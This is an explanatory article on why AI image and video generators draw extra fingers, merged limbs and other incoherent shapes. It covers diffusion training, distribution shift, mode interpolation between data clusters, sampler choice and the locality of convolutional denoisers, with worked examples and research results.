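# Why AI image and video generators produce incoherent shapes: distribution shift, diagnosis and what the failures show

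## How generators make images and video, and what it means to leave the training data

Image and video generators are programs that turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture or a short film. Many of the best known, including Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Sora, are diffusion models or close relatives, which start from random static and clean it up step by step until a picture appears. Their textures and lighting can pass for photography, but their shapes are sometimes incoherent. A hand may have a sixth finger, two bodies may merge at the hip, or a chair's legs may change between one frame and the next.

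In December 2024, the week OpenAI opened its video generator Sora to the public, the venture capitalist Deedy Das used it to make gymnastics clips. He posted them on X, writing that gymnastics was still the "Turing test for AI video". In the clip that spread furthest, a gymnast's arms and legs morph into one another as she tumbles across a mat. About nine seconds in, her head flies off and quickly reattaches, according to Neatorama's *Artificial Intelligence Hasn't Quite Mastered Gymnastics* (2024). Digital Camera World's *Horrifying yet hilarious viral gymnastics video* (2024) describes a photographer in the background with four hands, two on a bench and two on the camera, and an identical four-handed twin who appears later in a different spot.

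A shortage of training examples probably explains some of the errors in generated gymnastics, because gymnasts spend much of a routine upside down and moving fast, and footage of people walking is surely far more plentiful. But it doesn't explain the errors in the photographer, who is not doing gymnastics. Either photographers at sports events are also too rare in the training data, which is hard to believe, or some of these errors arise on quite ordinary material. To tell which, we need to know what the model does with its data.

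### From static to a picture

Training begins with a real image, which to the computer is a long list of numbers. Call it x_0. The training program mixes it with random noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is a list of the same length, made up of independent random numbers from a bell curve, and t is the noise level. The number ᾱ_t, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of original and noise. The result x_t is the original with a little grain when ᾱ_t is near 1 and almost pure static when it is near 0. The square roots keep the spread of the values roughly constant, so adding noise does not also make the image brighter or increase its contrast.

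The denoiser is a neural network that takes the noisy image x_t and the noise level and estimates the original clean image. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the true clean image x_0, across a vast number of images and all noise levels. No network can get this exactly right, because many different clean images could lie behind the same noisy one. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all those candidates, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy image, which is written E[x_0|x_t]. This average is close to a single sharp picture when the noise is light, but blends many pictures into a blur when the noise is heavy.

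From the average follows the score, the direction in which a noisy image must change to become more probable:

score = (√ᾱ_t · E[x_0|x_t] − x_t) / (1−ᾱ_t)

The term √ᾱ_t · E[x_0|x_t] is the estimated clean image, scaled down to its share of the mixture at this noise level. Subtracting x_t gives an arrow from the noisy image towards that scaled estimate. The denominator is the variance of the noise. When little noise remains, even a small departure from a real image is improbable, and dividing by the small variance makes the arrow long.

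Suppose the training images consist of one pixel, which is black (−1) or white (+1) equally often. At ᾱ_t = 0.8, a noisy value of 0.3 came from white with a probability of about 94 per cent, so the average clean value is about 0.87. The score is then (0.894 × 0.87 − 0.3) / 0.2, or about 2.4, which pushes the pixel firmly towards white. At a noisy value of exactly zero, the average is a grey that never occurs in the data, also zero, and the score is zero, so the pixel is not pushed either way.

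Generation, or sampling, works in reverse, starting from pure noise. A number called the seed fixes that noise, so the same seed, prompt and settings produce the same picture. At each step, the denoiser estimates the clean image, and the sampler moves the noisy image part of the way towards that estimate, lowering the noise level slightly. The denoiser then makes a new estimate from the result. A few dozen steps are often enough. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 20 to repaint parts of pictures with a version of FLUX. Because heavy noise hides fine detail and leaves only the coarse layout visible, the early steps settle roughly where the bodies are and the late ones fill in skin and fingers.

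FLUX belongs to a related family, flow matching, whose networks predict the straight line from noise to image instead of the image itself. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, write both families under one training objective, the squared gap between the network's prediction and a known target. The difference hardly matters here, because a flow model can also act as a denoiser. If the noisy image is (1−s)·x_0 + s·ε and the network predicts x_0 − ε, then adding s times the prediction to the noisy image gives an estimate of x_0.

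### Captions, compression and the reach of the network

Conditioning lets a user ask for a particular subject, such as a gymnast. The denoiser also receives a caption, which a separate network has turned into numbers, and learns the average of the clean images that fit both the noise and the words. Products usually strengthen the caption's influence with guidance, a sampling method that extrapolates from two of the denoiser's predictions. Caption quality matters a good deal, and OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes generating long, highly descriptive captions for the training footage so that the model follows instructions more closely. Captions still constrain only the details they tend to mention. Hardly anybody describing a photograph adds that the woman in it has two legs, so the model has to learn the number of legs from the pictures.

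Most large generators do not work on pixels directly either. An encoder first compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent image; noising and denoising take place there, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. Sora does this with video, and *GenShield* (2026) describes a more recent product, ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, as having the same general build. In Stable Diffusion the grid is eight times smaller along each side, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128 cells. A hand 40 pixels across then gets about five cells by five. Each cell holds several numbers, so five fingers can fit, but there isn't much room to spare. *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares five collections of images with labelled defects, and a hand defect tops the list in every one; its explanation is likewise that hands are small and intricate. (People also look at hands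 more closely than at, say, shrubbery, which may account for some of it.)

The denoiser's layers determine how the parts of a picture become consistent with one another. A convolution computes each output cell from a small window of the input, typically three cells by three, and applies the same weights at every position, so a single layer connects only neighbouring cells. After ten such layers, each output cell depends on a window of 21 by 21 cells. This window is the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence the network's output at one point. Designers widen it faster by shrinking the grid midway through the network. An attention layer instead cuts the grid into patches, computes for each patch how relevant every other patch is, and mixes in their contents accordingly, so one layer extends the receptive field to the whole picture. Transformers, the type of network in Sora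 and Seedream 4.5, rely on attention. But attention has to compare every pair of patches. With 4,096 patches there are nearly 17 million pairs, and doubling the number of patches quadruples the number of pairs.

Attention therefore gives the patch that holds a gymnast's third leg access to the patches that hold the other two, but the Sora clip suggests that the trained network does not always use this access.

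Video adds time as one more dimension of the same grid. Each of Sora's patches covers a small area of the picture over a short stretch of time, and the sampler cleans up many frames together rather than one after another. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this had solved the problem of keeping a subject the same when it briefly goes out of view. Das posted his gymnast video a day later. Her limbs came apart while she was in view, which is a different problem, and OpenAI had warned at launch that Sora produced unrealistic physics and struggled with complex actions over long durations.

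### What counts as leaving the training data

The captioned images or clips that a developer collects are a finite sample from a much wider pattern, called the training distribution. The support of this distribution is the set of images that have more than negligible probability under it. An image can belong to the support even if it was not in the training set, as a new photograph of a Labrador on a lawn surely does. Nearly all possible arrangements of pixels lie outside the support because they are random noise.

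Rare images can still be within the support. A picture of a gymnast halfway through a flip, for example, lies in a thinly populated part of it. The support consists of pictures paired with their captions, so a model trained on plenty of footage of a particular dance may still fail to produce it on request if that footage was captioned "woman dancing on stage".

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on. It matters because training corrects the denoiser's errors only on noisy versions of images from the training distribution. The network still returns an estimate for any other input, but one that training never corrected.

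A prompt can cause such a shift by asking for something rarely filmed. In *OpenAI's Super-Hyped Sora Goes Absolutely Freakshow*, Al-Sibai describes a Sora clip whose prompt asked for a gymnast to flip five times very fast and land in a bucket of mustard, a scene of which there is little footage. The clip showed the usual jumble of limbs, with a waterfall of something like yellow paint attached to the feet.

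Sampling settings can also take a generator outside its training data, even when the prompt is ordinary. If a user requests a landscape twice as wide as any training image, the network has to fill patches in positions that never occurred in training. Very strong guidance pushes the partly denoised image towards values that no noisy photograph would have.

The last way a model can leave its training data is through its own output. When OpenAI first announced Sora, Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI's New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora* explained that the tool could extend a clip by generating further clips in sequence. Each continuation then starts from generated frames, including any flaws in them. Models that always work this way are prone to exposure bias, the mismatch between training on real past frames and running on imperfect ones. A mild form occurs in every diffusion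 model, because the denoiser is trained on real images with added noise but, from the second sampling step onwards, receives the product of its own earlier estimates.

A picture can go wrong without any of the three, or at least without any in an obvious form. Zhang and colleagues adapted their prompts from captions of ordinary photographs, such as a commuter stepping into the back of a car, a horse turning through a narrow gate, or a dining table set for four. No prompt asked for an error. From about 13,000 images they picked out 356 with a single glaring defect. These numbers don't give a failure rate, because the researchers chose the images by hand and favoured scenes that tend to cause trouble, such as bodies partly hidden behind something or limbs that cross. The images do show that ordinary prompts can produce such defects, but not how common such scenes were in the training data,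 which outsiders can rarely find out. For Sora, OpenAI lists its sources by kind (public datasets, web crawls, licensed footage) but doesn't say how often a particular scene, such as an upside-down gymnast, appears in them.

### Glitches and reversions in the products of 2026

The errors described so far are all glitches, meaning visible breaks in coherence. Zhang and colleagues sort them into wrong counts of small parts, parts joined in impossible ways, single parts that are warped or smeared, bodies with an impossible overall build, and scenes that violate physics or contain nonsense text. The gymnast's wandering head counts as a part joined in an impossible way, and the photographer's extra hands count as an impossible overall build.

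Generators often respond to an unfamiliar request by producing something else. The Markup's *Generative AI is eating culture* (2026) describes 36 tests from late 2025, in which reporters asked four commercial video models (Sora, Google's Veo, Kuaishou's Kling and MiniMax's Hailuo) for nine specific dances. Thirty-five of the clips showed a human dancing, but none showed the requested dance. A little under a third had glitches such as extra limbs or a changing appearance. The rest were free of these common visible faults but still wrong. Emily Clarke, who has performed the bird dance of the Cahuilla people since she was seven, recognised only the skirts with ribbons.

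This is reversion, in which the output looks coherent but replaces what the user asked for with something common in the training data. We are inferring that these substitutes were common in the data, though the inference is a natural one. Unlike a glitch, a reversion can't be spotted without reading the prompt, and spotting one in Jalisco folklorico may also take someone who teaches the dance. Counts of extra fingers are therefore a poor measure of how often a model failed to produce what the user asked for.

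Still images are much less glitchy than they used to be. In July 2026, Digital Trends' *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers* compared Meta's Muse Image, Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 on prompts for a tired office worker, a café poster, a Manila food stall and a few other subjects. The writer had expected mangled hands but found that none of the tools "collapsed in the old funny ways"; he complained instead that everything looked like an advertisement. In one small reversion, all three produced generic premium earbuds when he asked for open-ear ones. This was one person's test of a handful of prompts, none of which asked for acrobatics.

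People who look for defects find many more. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), 23 participants judged 600 images from Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. A majority saw no defect in about a quarter of the images (136 of objects and scenes, and 18 of people and hands). The rest did not all contain glitches, because participants also counted an artificial, computer-graphics look as a defect. That look contributed to a category of overall defects that included half of Imagen's pictures. Midjourney's pictures looked more real but more often had a defect in a detail, 72 of them by majority verdict.

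Error rates depend heavily on the model and the prompt. Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts to strain anatomy, with gestures, hands touching hands and whole bodies in action, and had human raters look for errors. The raters found errors in 97.5 per cent of the images from SDXL, an open model from 2023, and in 45.2 per cent of those from FLUX.1-dev, from 2024. An automated judge, somewhat more lenient than the raters, found errors in 41.7 per cent of FLUX's images for the same prompts. For 1,250 descriptions of dance, acrobatics, film scenes and similar subjects, which were not written to test anatomy, it found errors in 22.3 per cent. Neither model represents the products of 2026, but the difference between them shows why quoting a single error rate for "AI images" would be misleading.

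Estimates for video vary even more. *PhyMotion* (2026) used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to examine 3,000 randomly chosen generated clips, and it flagged severe anatomical distortion in 2.7 per cent. The Markup's figure, a "little under a third", is much higher, but the Markup tested only dance and also counted slips such as clothes that change from frame to frame, and Gemini may well have missed some distortions. Both figures are compatible with the Markup reporters' observation that impossible limbs had become less frequent and harder to spot since similar tests in late 2024.

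Video generators are still weakest at fast, unusual movement. *HumanScore* (2026), a comparison of 13 video generators on 51 types of human motion, concludes that "visual realism is saturating, but motion realism is not". In ByteDance's report on its latest video model, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), several competitors and the company's previous model score low on intense sports motion, with 2.21 points for Sora 2 Pro and 2.00 for Seedance 1.5. The report claims a gain of more than 1.5 points for the new model, though a developer's scores for its own product call for some caution. OpenAI advertised Sora 2 as capable of Olympic gymnastics routines that earlier models could not manage. When Tom's Guide's *A year later, I tried to re-create the 'nightmare fuel' AI video* repeated the old gymnastics challenge with newer tools, Veo 3 produced impressive footage before and after the flip but did not keep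 the body coherent during it. Another user's clips from Kling 2.5 Turbo came closest, but viewers could see flaws when they slowed them down.

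## Samples that fall between clusters of training data

A generator trained only on ordinary pictures can still produce an impossible one, even with an ordinary prompt or no prompt at all. This can happen through mode interpolation, in which the model generates samples between separate clusters of training data, where no data exist. (A mode is a peak in a distribution, and each cluster has one.) For example, photographs of the backs of left hands and of right hands form two clusters. A hand with a thumb on each side lies between them, and diffusion models sometimes draw one even though neither set of photographs contains it.

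### How a sample gets caught in the gap

Suppose the training data are single numbers instead of images, half of them clustered around 1 and half around 2, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each cluster. Near the end of sampling, when the remaining noise also has a standard deviation of 0.05, most of the denoiser's task is working out which cluster a noisy value x came from. (The factor √ᾱ_t is so close to 1 by then that we can leave it out.) The data and the noise together have a variance of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, and comparing the two bell curves gives the weight that the ideal denoiser puts on the second cluster:

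w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 1.5) / 0.005))

This weight is 10 per cent at x = 1.489 and 90 per cent at x = 1.511, so the ideal denoiser switches clusters within about 0.022, although the clusters are 1 apart. Its estimate of the clean value jumps from 1.25 at x = 1.48 to 1.75 at x = 1.52. With a noise variance of 0.0025, the score is about −92 at 1.48 and +92 at 1.52. Between these points it is zero only at 1.5, and a value even slightly to either side is pushed further that way.

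A trained network has to reproduce this near-vertical step, but it usually produces a gentler one because networks fit gradual curves more easily than jumps. Training hardly corrects the error, because 1.5 is about seven standard deviations from either cluster and practically no noisy training examples land there. If the network spreads the switch over ten times the distance, the score at x = 1.52 is about 16 instead of 92. The sampler still moves the value towards 2, but only about a sixth as strongly, while the noise level keeps falling. When the steps run out, some values are still in the gap.

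Earlier in sampling, a value of 1.5 is ordinary. When the noise is 0.3, for example, many noisy training examples land there, and the ideal switch spans about 0.4, which a network can learn fairly easily. As the noise falls, the ideal switch narrows, but the network's version does not narrow with it. Which values end up in the gap depends on chance, so the same prompt can give a sound picture with one seed and an impossible one with another.

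### Experiments where the true distribution is known

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) first proposed this account in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* and tested it on data whose distribution they had chosen. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three clusters, at 1, 2 and 3, each with the standard deviation of 0.05 used above. They then generated 100 million samples so that even rare errors would appear. Some fell between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 3, where there was no training data. More training data and more sampling steps each made such samples rarer. When the researchers moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell into the widened gap than into the one between 1 and 2.

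In a two-dimensional experiment, the training data formed 25 clusters in a square grid. Stray samples appeared along the lines between nearest neighbours but not along the diagonals. Rotating the grid by 45 degrees rotated the pattern with it, so the stray samples follow the arrangement of the clusters, not the coordinate axes.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Aithal and colleagues replaced the network in the sampler with the exact formula for the score, which is known for clusters like these. The samples in the gaps disappeared. A plot of both scores showed that the network had flattened the jumps between clusters, mainly at the last 20 of the 1,000 noise levels.

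The next experiment, Simple Shapes, moves from numbers on a line to simple images. Each training image is 64 by 64 pixels and has three columns, one for a triangle, one for a square and one for a pentagon. Each column contains either its one shape or nothing, with equal probability, so no training image has two shapes of the same kind. Yet about 5 per cent of the generated images did, for instance two squares, one above the other. The model takes no prompt, so a prompt could not have caused these errors.

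Averaging the pixels of two training images, one with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom, would produce two faint squares, but the model drew two solid ones. Aithal and colleagues therefore argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal activations rather than in the pixels. They used t-SNE to make a two-dimensional map of the activations at the network's narrowest layer, and images with two squares lay between those with one square at the top and those with one at the bottom. Because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods but distorts distances, this is weaker evidence than the exact-score test.

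They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands from a collection covering 190 people. Some of the generated hands had too few fingers and others had six to eight, although none was blurred. In these photographs the hand fills the frame against a plain white background, so the errors can't be fully explained by the small size of hands in most pictures or by the objects that often hide part of them. But the experiment doesn't establish that the extra fingers come from mode interpolation. Nobody knows the exact score for hands, and the argument relies on the resemblance between a sixth finger and a second square.

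Working with the same collection of photographs, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* that some of their faulty hands have two thumbs, as one would expect halfway between the back of a left hand and the back of a right one. Others have five fingers and no thumb, and these do not lie between any of the orientations in the data.

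### Making the score smoother or sharper

If smoothing causes these errors, more smoothing should produce more of them. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tried this on three one-dimensional clusters by penalising large weights in the network, which keeps the function it learns gentle. The heavier the penalty, the smoother the score became and the more samples fell into the gaps. Smaller training sets had the same effect. On their version of the shapes data, a model trained on a quarter of the images went wrong 90 per cent of the time, against 29.5 per cent for the full set. (Both figures are far above Aithal and colleagues' 5 per cent, at least partly because this study also counts missing and misplaced shapes as errors.)

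They then tie smoothness to leaked probability in a proposition. For a point x outside the data,

p_θ(x) ≥ C_b · exp(−S·δ − L·δ²/2)

Here p_θ(x) is the probability density the model assigns to x, and δ is the distance from x to the nearest point of the support. C_b is the model's lowest density on the support, S is the largest magnitude of the score in the neighbourhood, and L limits how fast the score can change with position. The proof follows a straight line from the nearest point of the support to x. The score is the slope of the logarithm of the density, so limits on the score also limit how steeply the density can fall along this line. With S = 20, L = 100 and a distance of 0.2, the exponent is −6, and the model must assign x a density of at least 0.25 per cent of C_b. A generator with a weak score will therefore produce some samples where there are no data.

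The proposition supports the smoothing account less directly than Bhosale and colleagues suggest. S already caps the score along the whole line, so the term with S alone gives a valid floor (1.8 per cent in the example). The term with L, which stands for smoothness, only lowers that floor. Smoothness still matters indirectly, because the score is zero at the peak of a cluster and a score that changes slowly can't become strong within a short distance. The floor also shows only that a model with a weak score must leak, not that a model with a stronger score leaks less.

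Bhosale and colleagues add a penalty to training wherever the score changes too slowly, with most weight on the low noise levels. Measuring the change in every direction would take too much computation for images, so they use a quantity that is easier to compute, derived from the variances that the network predicts at each step. In models that work directly on pixels, errors on the shapes data fell from 29.5 to 3.0 per cent and errors on hands from 23.3 to 5.2 per cent, but illegal positions in generated pictures of chessboards fell only from 71 to 56 per cent. In latent models, the type used in most products, hand errors fell from 19.7 to 16.5 per cent and illegal chess positions from 11.7 to 9.3 per cent. Each figure is based on 600 generated images, so either of the differences in latent models could be due to chance.

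The score can also be sharpened without retraining the model. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, run the denoiser on the current value and on values slightly to either side, calculate the score's curvature from the three results, and subtract a small multiple of it. The effect resembles that of the sharpening filter in photo software. Images have too many directions to try each one, so they nudge all pixels up or down at random. In runs of 100,000 samples, the number that fell between clusters dropped from 250 to 28 for one-dimensional data and from 1,627 to 365 for a two-dimensional grid.

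On the shapes data, the correction reduced images with repeated shapes from 6.0 to 2.1 per cent of 1,000 images. But blank images rose from 1.3 to 5.3 per cent, and the share of good images did not improve (92.1 per cent before, 92.0 after). The correction moved samples out of the gap but did not turn them into valid pictures, and Chandran and colleagues call it destructive.

Dynamic Guidance, a method from Triaridis and colleagues, uses a classifier to find the most likely class for the partly denoised image at every step and push the image towards it. The chosen class can change as the image develops. This cut errors by 74 per cent on a shapes dataset and by 45 per cent on hands, compared with 11 and 18 per cent for the standard method, which fixes the class in advance.

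They sharpen only in chosen directions because interpolation is often useful. A skin tone between two in the training photographs gives a good new hand, while a finger position between two others may give a hand with six fingers. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, shows with calculations and experiments how smoothing lets a model generate new points along the line on which its training data lie. A network that learned the exact score of a finite training set would only reproduce that set. (Aithal and colleagues' test used the exact score of the whole distribution, which is known for artificial clusters but not for photographs.) Smoothing is therefore a source of six-fingered hands but also one reason generators can produce anything new, so no remedy can simply remove it.

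### Sampling steps and the number of fingers

Aithal and colleagues found fewer errors with more sampling steps, so adding steps might be an easy remedy. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, using three sets of images with fixed rules about how many of each thing an image can show. One set has simple shapes and another has rendered mugs, apples and clocks, and images in both show at most one of each kind. The third has 5,050 photographs of hands, all showing five fingers. For generated hands, one trained network set aside images too distorted to count, and another counted the fingertips in the rest.

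They compared two kinds of sampler. A deterministic sampler (the best known is DDIM) adds no noise after the start and can finish in a few dozen steps. A random sampler such as DDPM adds a little noise at every step and traditionally takes 1,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of generated images with each fault. Its last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Sampler | Shapes: wrong number | Hands: wrong number of fingers | Hands: too distorted to count | Wrong number among countable hands |
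|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, 25 steps | 3.5 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 15.8 |
| DDIM, 50 steps | 2.8 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 15.8 |
| DDIM, 100 steps | 2.3 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 16.3 |
| DDPM, 1,000 steps | 0.6 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 11.0 |

More steps helped with shapes, as expected, and helped a little with the mugs, apples and clocks. For hands, going from 25 to 100 steps raised the share with a wrong number of fingers. Fu and colleagues suggest that additional steps amplify local inconsistencies. The last column supports a simpler explanation. Extra steps made the fingers countable on many hands that would otherwise have been too distorted, and about one in six countable hands had the wrong number of fingers whatever the number of steps. On this reading the extra steps did little harm, but they clearly didn't fix the problem, and a more elaborate deterministic sampler did no better. Bhosale and colleagues also found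 no clear trend on chessboards between 50 and 250 steps.

The random sampler did best on every measure, but it took ten times as many steps as the longest deterministic run, so the table alone can't separate the effect of the fresh noise from that of the extra steps. In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) argue that the noise explains the difference. They prove that a deterministic sampler, late in its run, moves each sample to the line between its two nearest clusters and then along it. Near the midpoint, the pulls from the two clusters almost cancel, and the sample can stay there until the run ends unless fresh noise moves it away. In their experiments, the difference between the samplers remained when both took the same number of steps, and adding a few random steps to a deterministic run reduced the errors.

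Their proof assumes the exact score, and they present it as a challenge to the view that smoothing alone is to blame. It shows that a sample can get stuck without smoothing, but does little to show that many do. Ashiq and colleagues note that both samplers produce the same overall distribution when the score is exact and there is no numerical error, so only a tiny fraction of starting points can end in a gap that contains no data. The two accounts fit together if smoothing enlarges an otherwise negligible region around the midpoint and fresh noise then moves many samples out of it.

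Another result from Fu and colleagues is harder to explain by smoothing. They trained a model to generate each hand together with its silhouette, which shows the layout of the fingers without skin or shading. At 50 steps with the more elaborate deterministic sampler, the share of hands with the wrong number of fingers fell from 16.0 to 9.7 per cent. The new model had trained for longer, which may account for part of the improvement. Still, the method isn't designed to sharpen the score, so perhaps some of the extra fingers result less from smoothing than from the network's poor representation of a hand's layout.

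### Retraining on generated images

Generated pictures end up on the web and then in the training sets of later models. Aithal and colleagues simulated an extreme form of this, in which each model learns only from the output of the one before. On the grid of 25 clusters, each model was trained on its predecessor's stray samples as if they were real data, and it produced more of its own. By the twentieth generation the clusters had almost merged into one. On Simple Shapes, the share of images with repeated shapes grew exponentially from its initial 5 per cent. The decline was slower when the researchers discarded suspicious samples before each round, which they identified by estimates of the clean image that kept fluctuating during sampling.

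In practice, developers keep their real photographs, and Aithal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which including some real data in every round prevented the collapse. Retraining can even reduce errors. Bhosale and colleagues started with 90,000 images of playing cards, generated 15,000 more in each round, and added only those that a program had checked against the rules for a valid card. The error rate fell from 8.0 per cent to 1.1 per cent over six rounds. Their smoothness penalty was active throughout and the training set kept growing, so the drop can't be attributed to the filtering alone.

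A program can check whether a playing card follows the rules, but hands are harder to check. The fingertip counter in Fu and colleagues' study was right more than 99 per cent of the time, yet even it passes a hand with two thumbs as long as the hand has five fingertips.

### From small models to large ones

The Sora photographer with two hands on the bench and two on the camera looks like a blend of two ordinary poses. Mode interpolation would explain the extra hands, but that is a guess. Confirming it would require comparing the model's score with the true score between those poses, and nobody knows the true score for photographs of people.

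Fu and colleagues came closest to checking a large model directly. They generated 5,050 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from ten plain prompts, such as a request for a single human hand from the front with all fingers visible. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they counted only hands with six or more fingers as errors, since real photographs often show fewer than five fingers but hardly ever more. The number of steps and the type of deterministic sampler affected the errors in much the same way as in the small hand model. This is good evidence that small models are a fair guide to large ones for finger errors. It is weaker evidence that smoothing is the cause, because extra steps didn't reduce the errors in either model.

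Triaridis and colleagues tried their remedy on an older large model, Stable Diffusion 2.1. A prompt like "a horse in a field" doesn't specify whether the horse is standing, galloping or lying down, and they suggest that the model then produces something between these poses, with malformed legs. In this version of the remedy, a second AI model examines the picture as it forms and replaces the prompt with a more specific one that matches the emerging pose. Eighteen participants saw errors in 52.7 per cent of the ordinary images and in 45.3 per cent of the corrected ones. Errors were this frequent in the ordinary images even though a horse in a field is a very common request, so they depend little on strange prompts. The improvement is real but much smaller than on shapes or hand photographs, and some of it may come from the more detailed wording.

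The size of the training set could make the prediction more or less likely to hold. More data reduced the errors in every small experiment, and commercial models train on far more than 5,000 images, but they also have to cover many more clusters. Bhosale and colleagues' chess data consist of 190,000 boards out of some 10⁴⁴ possible positions, and their unmodified pixel model drew illegal boards most of the time. The human body can also take a great many poses, and even a large training set may contain few examples of any one pose.

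The evidence for mode interpolation is very strong on artificial clusters and suggestive on hands. In Bhosale and colleagues' hand experiment, differences in the error of the score accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the number of faulty images, which leaves plenty of room for other causes. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) focuses on spurious directions of variation in what the model has learned rather than on the course of sampling. The Simple Shapes results also have another possible explanation. In an image with two squares, each square is well drawn and in a permitted position. A network that filled in the top and bottom of the picture separately would produce the same image without having to bridge a gap between clusters.

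## Correct parts in an incorrect whole

A picture can be wrong even when each part is well drawn, as with Aithal and colleagues' doubled squares or a gymnast with an extra leg. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace such errors to the small area of the image that a network uses to compute each pixel. Their theory starts from the fact that a denoiser that did its training task perfectly could never produce a new picture.

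### A perfect denoiser only copies

The best estimate of the clean image is an average of all the candidates, weighted by probability. Developers have a finite set of training images, so for a denoiser that fits this set perfectly, those images are the only candidates. If y_i is the i-th training image, its weight in the average is

w_i = exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t · y_i‖² / (2(1−ᾱ_t))) / Z

The double bars and the square mean the squared difference summed over all pixels, and Z is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. The calculation needs no neural network, and it gives a training image more weight the closer that image, once scaled down, is to the noisy image.

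One training image gets almost all the weight early in sampling. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose two such images, on a scale from −1 to 1, differ by 0.5 in every number. At ᾱ_t = 0.1, a noisy version of either looks like static, but the image it was made from typically gets about 10¹⁸ times the weight of the other. Each sampling step moves the noisy picture towards the image with the most weight, which raises that weight further, and the run ends on an exact copy of a training image.

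Trained generators sometimes copy a training image, but usually they don't. Anything new in their pictures, good or bad, must therefore come from a failure to learn the exact score of the training set. The smoothing that causes mode interpolation is one such failure, and Kamb and Ganguli study another.

### Copying one window at a time

Kamb and Ganguli analyse networks that consist only of convolutions, with no attention. Such a network is local, which means that its estimate for a pixel depends only on a window around that pixel. Because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere, the network is also equivariant, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Kamb and Ganguli derive an exact formula for the best possible denoiser under these limits.

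With locality alone, the result is what they call the local score machine. Its weights are

w_i(p) = exp(−‖x_t[p] − √ᾱ_t · y_i[p]‖² / (2(1−ᾱ_t))) / Z(p)

where [p] stands for the window around pixel p. The estimate for pixel p is the average of the training images' values at p, with these weights. The formula differs from the previous one only in comparing windows instead of whole images, but this gives every pixel its own set of weights. The top left corner of a picture can settle on one training image while the bottom right settles on another.

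Adding equivariance gives the equivariant local score machine, which compares each window with windows from all positions in all training images. A patch from the top left of one photograph can then reappear at the bottom right of a new picture. (Equivariance without locality achieves little, since it yields only shifted copies of whole training images.)

Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process settles down, each pixel of the finished picture has the same value as the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. They call such pictures patch mosaics. Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and windows of three by three pixels. A perfect denoiser would produce only those two images. The local machines can produce any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own window. For example, they can produce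 a picture with a black left half and a white right half, because even at the border, six of the nine pixels in each window have the central pixel's colour. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with image size.

The window size in trained networks varies with the noise level. Kamb and Ganguli measured how strongly the output at one pixel responds to each input pixel, and found that the responsive area was large under heavy noise and small under light noise. Their theory can't predict these sizes, so they fitted the size to the trained network at each noise level. They then started the network and the formula from the same noise and compared the resulting pictures. They measured agreement with r², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than a flat average.

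On four collections of tiny images (handwritten digits, clothing, faces, and the mixed photographs of CIFAR10), the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-matched network and around 0.9 for the others. The match holds for individual pictures, not just for averages, even though the formula has nothing to train except the window sizes.

The edges of the picture also matter, because convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros, so a window near the edge contains a clue to its position. When Kamb and Ganguli removed this clue by joining opposite edges, both the network trained on digits and the formula produced something more like texture.

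### How a third leg appears

The networks trained on clothing drew some trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. The formula drew the same faults when it started from the same noise. Kamb and Ganguli attribute these faults to excessive locality late in sampling, when the window is less than about five pixels wide. If two places in the image are further apart than that, each becomes a trouser leg or not without any information about the total number of legs.

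A made-up example shows how often this would go wrong. Suppose every training image contains exactly one blob, equally often at each of four sites. A model whose window covers only one site can learn that a quarter of the images have a blob there, but nothing about the other three sites. It therefore fills each site independently with probability 1/4. The chance of exactly one blob is 4 × 1/4 × (3/4)³, or 42 per cent. The chance of none is (3/4)⁴, or 32 per cent, and the chance of two or more is the remaining 26 per cent. Every blob is well drawn, and the average number per image is still one.

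Widening the window to two sites helps only a little. The model then never puts two blobs in the same pair of sites, but each pair independently gets a blob half the time, so only 50 per cent of the pictures contain exactly one blob. The error disappears only when the window covers all four sites.

Real sampling does better than this for two reasons. Windows are larger in the early steps, when the rough layout forms, so a third leg probably appears only if those steps leave the layout undecided. Also, a local network can't pass information across the whole picture in one step, but over many steps each region can influence the next. Repeated objects are more likely in an oversized picture because these limited windows have more space to cover.

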